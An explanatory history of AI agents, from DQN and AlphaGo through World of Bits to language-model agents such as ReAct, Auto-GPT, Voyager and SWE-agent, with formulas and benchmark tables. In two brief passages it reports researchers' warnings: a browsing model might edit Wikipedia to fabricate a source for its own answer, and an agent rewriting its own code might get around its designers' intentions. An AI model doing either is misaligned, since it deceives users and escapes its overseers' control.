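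Siri has mostly been a way to give commands by voice. It can take actions, such as setting a timer, but it has little of an agent loop because it doesn't usually observe the result and choose what to do next. In 2018 Apple added Shortcuts, which let people build their own sequences of actions. This brought back the approach that Maes and Kozierok had criticised in 1993 for demanding too much of users.

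In June 2024 Apple announced a Siri that would draw on a person's messages and e-mail, understand what was on the screen and act across several apps. In March 2025 it postponed these features. At the start of 2026, Siri could control many of the phone's functions and smart-home devices, run shortcuts, use some features of other apps and pass harder questions to ChatGPT. That January, Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would help power a more personal Siri, planned for later that year. Other companies were already selling agents that could fill in forms and shop on websites, though these usually asked the user to confirm a purchase.

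## Deep reinforcement learning: from Atari games to early web agents

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton showed that a deep neural network could sort photographs into categories much better than earlier programs. Their network, AlexNet, led much of the field to switch to deep learning. Most of the networks that followed were tools that could do only the job they were trained for, such as labeling images or translating text.

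Training such a network takes many examples with known answers. The network makes a guess, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the error. But someone learning a video game isn't given the correct moves and has to learn from the score, which may change long after the move that affected it.

Reinforcement learning is meant for this situation. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro combined it with a small neural network in TD-Gammon, which played backgammon at the level of the best human players. Similar programs for chess and Go did less well, and many researchers concluded that the method suited only backgammon.

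### DQN and the Atari games

DeepMind, a London company, tried the combination again with a deep network. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari 2600 games from the screen image and the score.

DQN's network is much like an image classifier, except that it outputs a number for each joystick action instead of for each category, such as "cat". Its input is the last four frames of the game, since a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. A simple program sends the action with the highest number to the game, collects the next frames and repeats. It also picks some actions at random, all of them at first and later one in ten, so that it keeps trying new things.

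Each number estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes that action and plays well afterwards. DQN improves these estimates with a version of Q-learning, a method from 1989. The basic update is:

*Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]*

The example values below are for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
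|---|---|---|
| *s* | The current situation | The ball is just below a brick |
| *a* | The action taken | Move the paddle left |
| *Q(s, a)* | The current estimate of future reward | 4.5 |
| *r* | The reward that follows immediately | 1, for breaking the brick |
| *s′* | The next situation | The ball is on its way down |
| *max Q(s′, a′)* | The estimate for the best action *a′* in the next situation | 4 |
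| *γ* | The discount, which makes later rewards count for less | 0.99 |
| *α* | The learning rate, or how far to move the estimate | 0.1 |

The new evidence suggests a value of 1 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.96, which is 0.46 higher than the old estimate of 4.5. The update moves the estimate a tenth of the way, to 4.546. Repeating this update many times passes the value of a reward back to the earlier actions that made it possible.

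DQN can't store an estimate for every possible screen because there are far too many, so it adjusts the network's weights to move the output toward 4.96. This also changes the estimates for similar screens, which lets the agent handle screens it has never seen but can make training unstable.

DeepMind used two methods to prevent this. **Experience replay** stores the last million steps of play and trains the network on random samples from them. Without it, the network would train on consecutive frames, which are nearly identical, and an agent that currently prefers to move left would train mostly on the left side of the screen. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that switching replay off made DQN much worse. The **target network**, which DeepMind added in the 2015 version, is an older copy of the network. The target of 4.96 depends on the network's own estimate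 of 4, so every adjustment to the network would also move the target. DQN therefore takes the 4 from the older copy, which it replaces only every 10,000 steps.

In 2015 DeepMind tested DQN on 49 games. It used the same design and settings for all of them but trained a separate network for each, on the equivalent of about 39 days of continuous play. DQN beat earlier learning methods in 43 games. DeepMind also compared it with a professional games tester, on a scale where random play scores 0% and the tester 100%, and counted 75% or more as human-level. DQN reached this in 29 games. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) reprints all the scores, including these:

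| Game | Random play | Person | DQN | DQN on the human scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,707% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 9.3 | 18.9 | 132% |
| River Raid | 1,339 | 13,513 | 8,136 | 57% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 13% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 1,788 | 2.5% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

In Breakout, DQN learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind it. But it scored below 75% of the human score in 20 games, including the last four in the table. Of the other 16, it scored under 20% in Gravitar, Frostbite, Asteroids, Bowling and Double Dunk, and between 26% and 70% in Seaquest, Venture, Alien, Amidar, Zaxxon, Bank Heist, Centipede, Chopper Command, Wizard of Wor, Battle Zone and Asterix.

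DQN's clearest failure was on Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb down ladders and jump over a skull to reach a key before scoring any points. Random moves almost never reach the key, so DQN had no reward to learn from.

Some of the better scores also depended on where play began. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports results for games started from positions human players had reached. DQN's score dropped from 70% to slightly worse than random in Asterix and from 43% to 7% in Alien, though it rose in Assault. DQN had apparently learned to play some games mainly from positions it usually reached in its own play. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), researchers first reported success in a standard set of 57 games in 2020, with a system that used an extra controller to manage the learning.

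Kumaran and Hassabis hoped that this kind of technology would one day let people ask the Google app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe. Nwana and Ndumu had imagined a similar travel agent in 1999. However, a backpacking trip has no equivalent of the score that an Atari game provides many times a minute.

### AlphaGo's predictor, self-play and search

Go players take turns placing stones on a board with 361 points. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can check every continuation. DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, started with a tool that predicted which move a strong human player would make.

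Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, trained a 13-layer network on about 30 million positions from an online Go server. It treated the board as an image and the possible moves as categories. The network predicted the expert's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best network from any other group. They then made three additions:

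- **Self-play.** A copy of the predictor played against earlier versions of itself. Training made its moves more likely if it won the game and less likely if it lost. This copy beat the original predictor in more than 80% of games.
- **A value network.** This second network looks at a position and estimates who will win. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, because a network trained on many positions from the same games had memorised the results.
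- **Search.** AlphaGo tries out possible continuations before each move. It starts with moves the predictor considers likely, and increasingly favours those that turn out well. To judge a new position, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, a very fast simulated game played to the end. After a few seconds it plays the move it has explored most often.

DeepMind measured the contribution of each part by removing it. The results are Elo ratings, on which a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games:

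| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Predictor alone, without search | 1517 |
| Search with the value network and rollouts, but a much simpler predictor | 2077 |
| Search with the predictor and value network | 2177 |
| Search with the predictor and rollouts | 2416 |
| Search with all three | 2890 |

The best commercial program, Crazy Stone, was rated 1929. Without search, the predictor was a weaker player than Crazy Stone, even though it was very good at predicting expert moves. Adding search and rollouts raised its rating by about 900 points, and adding the value network raised it by another 474.

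The benefit of self-play is harder to isolate. The self-play network played better on its own, but the search worked better with the original predictor of human moves. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a wider range of promising moves, whereas self-play training settles on a single best one. Self-play helped the finished program mainly by supplying the games that trained the value network.

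AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, the first time a program had defeated a professional in the full game without a handicap. The following March a later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1.

AlphaGo is close to the border between agents and tools. Karnofsky had listed the chess program Rybka as a tool, and a Go player could likewise use AlphaGo to suggest a move and then decide whether to play it. AlphaGo was an agent in these matches because DeepMind had committed to playing whatever move it chose. DQN would be much harder to use as an adviser because it chose an action about 15 times a second.

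### Universe and World of Bits

OpenAI was founded in December 2015. One of its early technical goals was to build a single agent that could solve a wide variety of games, rather than one network per game, and it named DeepMind's work as the inspiration. A year after its founding, it released Universe, which let an agent use almost any program that a person could.

According to the documentation for OpenAI's *Universe*, the agent received screen pixels and sent back keyboard and mouse events, such as pressing the up arrow or clicking at a certain point. The program it controlled could run on the same computer or a remote one, and didn't need any changes. This avoided one of the problems that had held up the assistants of the 1990s, because an airline wouldn't have to open its booking system to an agent that could use its website.

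The first release of Universe had more than 1,000 environments, including Atari games, browser games and small tasks on web pages. Only a few hundred came with a reward signal, which the agent received through a separate channel. For the rest, someone still had to find a way to measure success. The programs also ran in real time, at up to 60 frames a second, so they didn't wait for the agent to choose an action. Sutskever, who had helped create AlexNet and AlphaGo and was then at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that Universe's most important product would be general-purpose algorithms that could apply their experience to new problems.

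In *World of Bits* (2017), Shi, Karpathy and colleagues focused on the web. Real websites are difficult for reinforcement learning because they change and because an agent learning by trial and error might book thousands of flights. The researchers paid crowdworkers to write questions that could be answered on a real website and to demonstrate how to answer them with a keyboard and mouse. The researchers stored the web traffic so that an agent could practise offline on a copy of the site. They also made simpler tasks on specially built pages, such as playing tic-tac-toe.

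The agents first learned to imitate the demonstrations and then practised with rewards for completing the tasks. They completed a range of tasks but remained well behind people. The Decoder's *OpenAI's latest agent brings its long-standing 2017 vision for advanced AI capabilities* calls this a "large gap", and OpenAI was still trying to close it years later with different methods.

The main obstacle was sparse reward, as in Montezuma's Revenge. Suppose a form takes eight correct actions, and the agent has 20 options each time. Acting at random, it would succeed about once in 20⁸, or 26 billion, attempts. At one attempt per second this would take about 800 years, and a real screen has far more than 20 places to click. Until the first success, every attempt earns the same reward, even one with seven correct steps, so the agent can't learn which actions help. In Pong, by contrast, even a random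 player wins a point every few games.

A person filling in the form already knows what "departure date" means and that the "Search" button probably comes last. These agents had to learn this from demonstrations and rewards, which made a first success much less likely.

In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) explain that a single mistake on a web task can ruin the whole sequence. They used demonstrations to restrict what the agent tried, for example to clicking on a text box and typing. *Learning to Navigate the Web* instead trained a version of DQN on smaller pieces of an instruction before the whole. This agent completed several difficult tasks every time without human demonstrations, and could handle forms with up to 100 elements. Agents could therefore learn despite sparse reward, at least on small practice pages.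 But both methods worked by making success easier to find on a known kind of task, and using an unfamiliar website is considerably harder.

Universe didn't last long. OpenAI later deprecated it in favour of Retro, a library for training agents on classic video games.

### Were these agents too early?

Andrej Karpathy, who worked on World of Bits at OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that people "kept trying to get the full thing too early" (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). By "the full thing" he meant agents, and his examples were the Atari work, Universe and World of Bits.

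Karpathy had always doubted that games would lead to something like an AI accountant, so he wanted an agent that did office work on a real computer. He now thinks this was so premature that OpenAI shouldn't have been working on it. Rewards were so sparse that the agents would have used enormous amounts of computing power and learned almost nothing. He thinks they first needed the knowledge and abilities that a language model acquires by learning to predict internet text.

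Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, takes the opposite view. Patel, who had also interviewed Sutton, told Karpathy that in Sutton's view animals learn from experience without labels or a library of text, so an AI should be able to work out from scratch what is happening on a computer screen. Karpathy replied that animals don't really start from scratch. A zebra can run minutes after birth, he said, because evolution has built in much of what it needs, and training on internet text is a crude but practical substitute for evolution. Patel objected that evolution provides a way of learning rather than the knowledge itself.

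AlphaGo's history offers some support to both. The original version first learned by imitating human players, as Karpathy would recommend. But in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from self-play, without using human games, and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

However, Go has features that most computer tasks lack. Somebody wins every game, so even two players who move at random will produce a useful reward. Go can also be simulated perfectly, so an agent can play millions of games without doing any damage. Sutton may be right that a better algorithm could learn to use a computer without human text, but nobody in 2016 had one. Karpathy's explanation seems right for the methods of the time.

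Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, agrees with Karpathy that researchers pursued agents too soon, and adds that new abilities tend to arrive quickly once the groundwork exists. He disputes Karpathy's estimate that useful agents would take another decade. One of Karpathy's reasons, that agents "can't do computer use", is already out of date, because agents built on language models can now operate ordinary software.

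If these projects were premature, people can't have started them to compete with working agents, because there were no successful web agents at the time. OpenAI had wealthy backers, a long-term goal and DeepMind's example, so ambition and the influence of earlier work seem more likely reasons.

World of Bits failed, but it influenced later projects. The Decoder reports that Casey Chu, who worked on a later OpenAI agent, told an interviewer that its computer-use part was codenamed "World of Bits 2". World of Bits was also among the main inspirations for WebShop, a simulated shop for testing language agents, according to a post by Yang (2022). Some of the people who built agents that did learn to use computers were therefore returning to an old plan with better core technology.

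### YouTube's recommender

Reinforcement learning reached many more people through YouTube. In 2019 Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google described a recommender trained with REINFORCE, the algorithm behind AlphaGo's self-play. It used what people went on to watch to learn which recommendations led to more reward over a longer period, whereas a conventional recommender predicts which video someone will click on next.

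REINFORCE makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it. YouTube couldn't let an untrained agent experiment on its users, so the recommender learned from records of what earlier systems had shown people. This creates a bias, because a video that the old system showed often will appear in the records more often, whether or not it was a good choice. The recommender therefore used a corrected update:

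*change in weights ∝ [π(a | x) / β(a | x)] × R × ∇ log π(a | x)*

Here *x* is what the system knows about the user, *a* is the video and *R* is the reward that followed. *π* is the probability that the new system would recommend the video, and *β* is the probability that the old one did. The last term is the direction in which to change the weights to make the recommendation more likely. If the old system showed a video 2% of the time and the new one would show it 6% of the time, the record counts three times as much.

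*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, in which the old system showed the worst items most often. The learner found the best item with the correction but favoured items in the middle without it.

YouTube shows several videos at once, so the second-best choice matters too. A further change, the top-K correction, stops the system from putting all its probability on a single video. In another simulation, one item was worth 10 points, one was worth 9 and the rest were worth 1. The ordinary correction chose the best item almost every time, while the top-K version split its choices roughly 60 to 40 between the best two.

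Google tested these changes on live traffic, comparing each new version with the previous one, so the gains from the separate tests can't simply be added together. The top-K correction raised the time people spent watching by a little under 1%. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the design to whole sessions of use.

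The recommender fits the definition of an agent fairly well. It observes what someone watches, chooses what to show next in pursuit of a goal that Google set, and responds to the result. To the user, though, it looks like a tool that offers a list of videos to pick from or ignore. Whether it counts as an agent depends on whether the action is showing a video or watching one. DQN and the systems trained in World of Bits were obviously agents but did no practical work. The recommender brought the agent loop into a product used by huge numbers of people, who still saw a list of videos.

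## Language models in agent loops, 2021–2024

A language model starts with much of the everyday knowledge that the agents in World of Bits lacked, because its training text includes instruction manuals, recipes, forum posts about broken software and records of people typing commands. Between 2021 and 2024, researchers and hobbyists used language models to control a web browser, a kitchen robot, a Minecraft character and a programmer's command line.

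GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, continued whatever text it was given. People had it answer questions, translate and write, but its output had no effect until someone used it.

### How a text predictor chooses an action

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Running it again and again produces a longer text. To make an agent out of this, a programmer writes a scaffold that does the following:

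1. It gives the model a text that describes the task and lists the commands the model may use, often with a few worked examples.
2. The model continues the text. After a description like this, a likely continuation is a sensible command.
3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the text.
4. The model continues the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a command that means it has finished.

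Suppose someone wants to know whether they can return a book to the library in Millbrook, an invented town, after 6 pm on Thursday 13 August. The loop might go like this:

| Step | The model writes | The scaffold adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | search: Millbrook library opening hours | "Thursday 9–8. For summer hours, see Notices." |
| 2 | open: Notices | "In August the library closes at 5 every day." |
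| 3 | finish: No, it closes at 5 that day. | Nothing. It displays the answer and stops. |

The model based its second command on the output of the first. Its weights stayed the same throughout, and its only memory of step 1 was the text in its context. At each step *t*, the model supplies a probability *π(aₜ | cₜ)* for each action *aₜ*, where the context *cₜ* = (*o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ*) lists all the observations and actions so far. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the scaffold a "harness" and defines an agentic language model as the model plus its harness.

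### A browser and a robot's skills

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step the model received a question, part of a web page and a summary of its progress, and had to reply with one of ten commands, such as to search Bing, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. After at most 100 actions, it wrote an answer based on the passages it had quoted.

GPT-3 couldn't write these commands in the right format without further training, so OpenAI collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and trained the model to imitate them. People also compared about 21,500 pairs of the model's answers, and OpenAI used these comparisons to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT generated 64 answers to each question and submitted the one the second model ranked highest. Most of the questions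 came from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. People preferred WebGPT's answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Reinforcement learning added little once the system could choose among 64 answers.

WebGPT ran an agent loop, but its users saw a tool that answered questions. The model couldn't fill in forms. Nakano and colleagues pointed out that a model with access to forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer.

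A robot has a more basic problem. If someone has spilled a drink, a language model may recommend a vacuum cleaner even if the room doesn't contain one. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, dealt with this in SayCan, a Google system for a wheeled robot with one arm. The robot had already learned a set of skills, such as finding a sponge or picking it up. SayCan gave each skill a score:

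*score = p(the skill is a useful next step) × p(the skill will succeed from here)*

The first probability came from a language model, PaLM, which judged how well the skill's description continued a written plan. The second came from a network trained by reinforcement learning, which used the robot's camera image. With invented numbers, the scores after a spill might be:

| Skill | Useful | Will succeed | Score |
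|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The robot looks for a sponge first because it can't pick up one that isn't there. Once it has found one, the estimated probability of successfully picking it up rises, and SayCan chooses that skill next.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, it chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time. In a real office kitchen, these figures were 81% and 60%. Without the estimates of whether each skill would succeed, it planned correctly only 67% of the time. It did worst on long tasks, usually because the language model stopped too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. Replacing PaLM with a weaker language model cut the completion rate in the mock kitchen from 74% to 61%,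 so a better language model could improve a robot's performance without any improvement in its skills.

### ReAct and reasoning between actions

SayCan's language model only ranked skills. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) let the model write out its reasoning between actions. In the library example, it might write "It will be August, so the normal hours may not apply" before opening the notices. A thought like this changes nothing outside the model, but it becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its next action. The researchers gave PaLM one to six worked examples in which a person had written down both thoughts and actions, and did not train it for the task.

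They compared ReAct with the same model acting without thoughts and, on two of the four tests, with the model reasoning without actions. HotpotQA has questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and Fever has claims to check against Wikipedia. ALFWorld is a text game about household tasks, and WebShop is the simulated shop partly inspired by World of Bits. The figures are percentages of correct answers or completed tasks:

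| Method | HotpotQA | Fever | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 28.7 | 57.1 | – | – |
| Reasoning alone | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Acting alone | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |

The ALFWorld scores are for the best of six prompts, and ReAct averaged 57 across all six. Thoughts improved the agent on all four tests. But ReAct did slightly worse on HotpotQA than the same model answering from memory, so an agent loop didn't reliably improve question answering. The best scores, 35.1 on HotpotQA and 64.6 on Fever, came from switching between the two methods when one failed to give an answer or gave inconsistent ones.

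Yao and colleagues also examined a sample of HotpotQA answers by hand. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures when the model reasoned alone, and none of ReAct's. However, reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for reasoning alone. In one frequent error, the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful.

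Results on ALFWorld and WebShop show how much a language model's existing knowledge helped agents. An earlier ALFWorld agent learned from 100,000 demonstrations for each type of task and completed 37% of the games, while ReAct needed only two examples per prompt. This supports Karpathy's view that web agents needed language models first. Human experts still did better on WebShop, completing 59.6% of the tasks. Neither test can show whether agents are better than tools, because both require actions.

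The thoughts may not have been responsible for ReAct's success. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's performance on tasks like ALFWorld mainly to worked examples that closely resembled the test problems. Small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could reduce performance. The loop itself lasted, and *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on industrial 3D printing, still describes ReAct's cycle of thought, action and observation as a general method.

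### Auto-GPT and Voyager

In March 2023 the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's new GPT-4 model in a similar loop. A user typed a goal, and the model divided it into subtasks and worked through them, using web searches and files. The user could approve each action or let the program continue by itself. Within about a month, Auto-GPT had more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

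Millions of people had already used ChatGPT, which could explain how to research a market or start a business. Auto-GPT was meant to do the work itself, and anyone with some technical skill and an OpenAI account could try it. The results were mostly disappointing. Users watched it repeat searches, pursue side issues and run up charges without finishing.

A more controlled comparison comes from Minecraft, a game in which players explore, gather materials and craft tools. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built an agent that used GPT-4 to write short programs for a Minecraft character. It worked like this:

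1. GPT-4 proposes a task, based on the character's possessions and surroundings and on earlier successes and failures. The overall goal is to discover as many different things as possible.
2. The scaffold finds the five most relevant programs in a library of skills, and GPT-4 uses them to write a new one.
3. The game runs the program and returns any errors. In one case GPT-4 tried to make an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist in Minecraft, and changed the program to make a wooden axe instead.
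4. A separate call to GPT-4 judges whether the task succeeded and, if not, suggests what to fix.
5. If the task succeeded, the program goes into the library. After four failed rounds, Voyager tries another task.

The library does a similar job to Shakey's saved plans and Soar's chunking, since all three store a solution for later use. Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with their own Minecraft versions of ReAct and Auto-GPT, and gave each three runs of up to 160 rounds. The table shows the average number of rounds before an agent first made each kind of tool:

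| Agent | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| Auto-GPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |
| Voyager without its library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run of three |

Voyager and Auto-GPT then attempted four unfamiliar tasks in a new world, with three attempts at each. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts and Auto-GPT in none. Auto-GPT with Voyager's library succeeded in four, while Voyager without the library still succeeded in 11, though more slowly. The library therefore explains only part of the difference. Voyager's separate check on whether it had succeeded, which Auto-GPT lacked, was probably more important.

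Neither ReAct nor Auto-GPT was designed for Minecraft, so the comparison may be unfair to them. Voyager also had an easier task than a human player because it received information about the game as text and used ready-made commands for actions such as crafting. But Auto-GPT used the same model as Voyager, GPT-4, and received the same error messages, which suggests that the model's abilities were not the only thing that limited Auto-GPT's performance.

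### Compounding errors, loops and lost goals

Auto-GPT's main problem was the accumulation of errors that had also limited Siri, but over much longer tasks. At 95% reliability per step, an agent's chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance falls quickly as tasks get longer:

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
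| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A chatbot that is right 95% of the time can be very useful because a person reads each answer before relying on it, but an agent with the same accuracy may act on a mistake and base its next 19 steps on it.

The calculation understates the agent's chance of success if the agent can notice and repair its mistakes. If it repairs four out of five, only 1% of steps leave a lasting error instead of 5%, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. A check like Voyager's can therefore make a large difference without any improvement in the underlying model.

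Running a language model in a loop made its errors worse, because a model tends to continue patterns in its text. If the record already contains the same failed search three times, a fourth is fairly likely. Auto-GPT also had trouble keeping track of long tasks. The standard version of GPT-4 could take in only about 6,000 words at once, so Auto-GPT repeated the user's goal in each prompt but had to leave out much of what had happened since. It could then redo finished work, or pursue a subtask long after it had stopped serving the goal. Auto-GPT left the model to determine when to drop a subtask, whereas BDI agents such as those in OASIS had explicit rules for dropping an intention once it had succeeded or become impossible.

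### Fixing software with and without a loop

A clear test of agency in this period used SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems that people had reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A system receives a report and the project's code, and must change the code so that it passes a set of tests. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of using the same language models on these problems. Without a loop, a keyword search selected some relevant files, and the model wrote its changes in one go. With their system, SWE-agent, the model could search the project, open and edit files, run programs and respond to the results.

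SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 simpler problems. The costs are averages for the problems that each system solved in the full set:

| Model and method | SWE-bench | Cost | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no loop | 1.31% | $0.13 | 2.67% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, loop with an ordinary command line | – | – | 11.00% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent | 12.47% | $1.59 | 18.00% |
| Claude 3 Opus, no loop | 3.79% | $0.25 | 4.33% |
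| Claude 3 Opus, SWE-agent | 10.46% | $2.59 | 13.00% |

With SWE-agent's loop, GPT-4 Turbo solved more than nine times as many problems on the full SWE-bench set, and Claude 3 Opus nearly three times as many, at 10 to 12 times the cost. On the Lite set, slightly over half of GPT-4 Turbo's gain came from a loop with an ordinary command line, and the rest came from commands designed for a language model. For example, SWE-agent showed 100 lines of a file at a time and rejected any edit that introduced a syntax error. Without the syntax check, its score fell from 18% to 15%.

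Errors in SWE-agent's runs were also not independent of one another, contrary to the assumption behind the simple arithmetic. When the model began an edit, it had a 90.5% chance of eventually getting a valid one. After one failed attempt, the chance dropped to 57.2%. Yang and colleagues classified 23.4% of the unsolved Lite problems as cases in which failed edits had led to more failed edits. Successful runs typically ended after 12 steps, whereas unsuccessful ones averaged 21.

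This is strong evidence that the models did better with a loop than with a single attempt. But SWE-agent gave them several advantages at once, including more computing time, access to the whole project and the ability to run code. A program could provide all of these without letting the model decide what to do next.

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, built such a program. It follows the same procedure for every problem:

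1. **Find the fault.** The model selects suspicious files, then the relevant parts of those files, and finally the places to edit.
2. **Write repairs.** The model produces 40 possible changes.
3. **Choose one.** The program runs the project's existing tests and a new test, written by the model, that tries to reproduce the fault. It then picks the most common change among those that did best.

Agentless solved 32% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite at an average cost of $0.70 per problem, using GPT-4o. SWE-agent with the same model solved 18.3% at $2.53. Agentless beat every open-source agent in the comparison, though it solved only four more of the 300 problems than the best of them. Several commercial agents did better, and the top one solved 43%, but their developers hadn't released the code, and most hadn't said which model they used. OpenAI used Agentless to demonstrate the coding ability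 of GPT-4o and its later o1 models.

Xia and colleagues argued that the agents of the time misused their commands, got confused over runs of 30 or 40 turns, and couldn't tell when information was misleading. A fixed procedure avoided much of this because a bad result in one step couldn't change which step came next. Agentless is a tool by the definition used here, since its developers chose the order of the steps and it returned a suggested change. People apply these labels loosely. *Agentic AI Software Engineers* (2025), for example, acknowledges that Agentless has no autonomy but still calls it an "AI software engineer".

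The two experiments suggest that in 2024 a model did much better when it could search a project and test its work, but didn't yet gain much from deciding the order of the steps itself.

### Coding agents and fixed pipelines in 2026

Models have improved a great deal since these scores were recorded, including in the areas where Agentless's developers had found them weak. By 2025, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules could plan a change, edit several files, run tests, try again after a failure and submit the result for a person to review, according to *Vibe Coding vs. Agentic Coding* (Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee, 2025). In late 2026, coding agents often finish work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

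A developer can set the steps for fixing a small bug in advance because they are nearly always the same: find the fault, change the code and test it. A fixed pipeline can't easily handle a day-long project, where the right next step depends on what the earlier ones turned up. Agents have therefore overtaken pipelines for open-ended programming, but a pipeline remains a sensible choice for a routine job if cost and predictability matter more than flexibility.

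Many systems now combine the two. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports a shift toward scaffolds in which developers specify the permitted stages and the points where a person must approve, and the model decides what to do within each stage. It still lists infinite loops as an unsolved problem. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) proposes redesigning software itself for machines to use, and regards special interfaces like SWE-agent's as temporary. Other developers instead trained models to use the same screens as people.

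### CoALA and the return of Soar's vocabulary

By 2023 there were many language-model agents, and their developers used different words for similar parts. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common framework, CoALA, based on Soar and other cognitive architectures.

They start from a similarity between language models and production rules. The earliest production systems rewrote strings of symbols. A rule such as *XYZ → XWZ* means that the string XYZ may become XWZ. A language model also turns one string into another, by adding a continuation *Y* to a prompt *X*:

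*X → X Y, with probability P(Y | X)*

A language model is a bit like an enormous set of rules in which many rules match at once, each with its own probability. Having to write rules by hand was one of Soar's main limitations, and a language model avoids it. But people can't read the model's rules, so it is harder to predict or correct what the system will do.

Soar needed a decision cycle to control its rules, and Sumers and colleagues argue that a language model needs something similar. In each cycle, a CoALA agent proposes possible actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out. An action can be external, such as clicking a link, or internal, such as reasoning or looking something up in memory. CoALA also takes over Soar's division of memory:

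| Memory | In Soar | In a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working | The current situation, goals and intermediate results | Information the scaffold keeps for the current decision, some of which goes into the prompt |
| Procedural | If-then rules | The model's weights, the scaffold's code and skills such as Voyager's |
| Semantic | Facts about the world | Stored notes, such as "there is no dishwasher in the kitchen" |
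| Episodic | Past experiences | Records of earlier events or attempts |

The framework makes the agents easier to compare. In this scheme, neither SayCan nor ReAct has long-term memory. SayCan evaluates a fixed set of actions, while ReAct adds reasoning and proposes one action at a time. Voyager can also store and retrieve skills. Sumers and colleagues warn that letting an agent change its procedural memory is riskier than letting it store facts, because new code can introduce bugs or let the agent get around its designers' intentions.

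The correspondence with Soar is only partial. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) points out that CoALA does not require an equivalent of chunking, the process by which Soar automatically saves the results of its reasoning. A language-model agent stores a lesson only if its scaffold provides for this, and the model has to decide which details are worth keeping.

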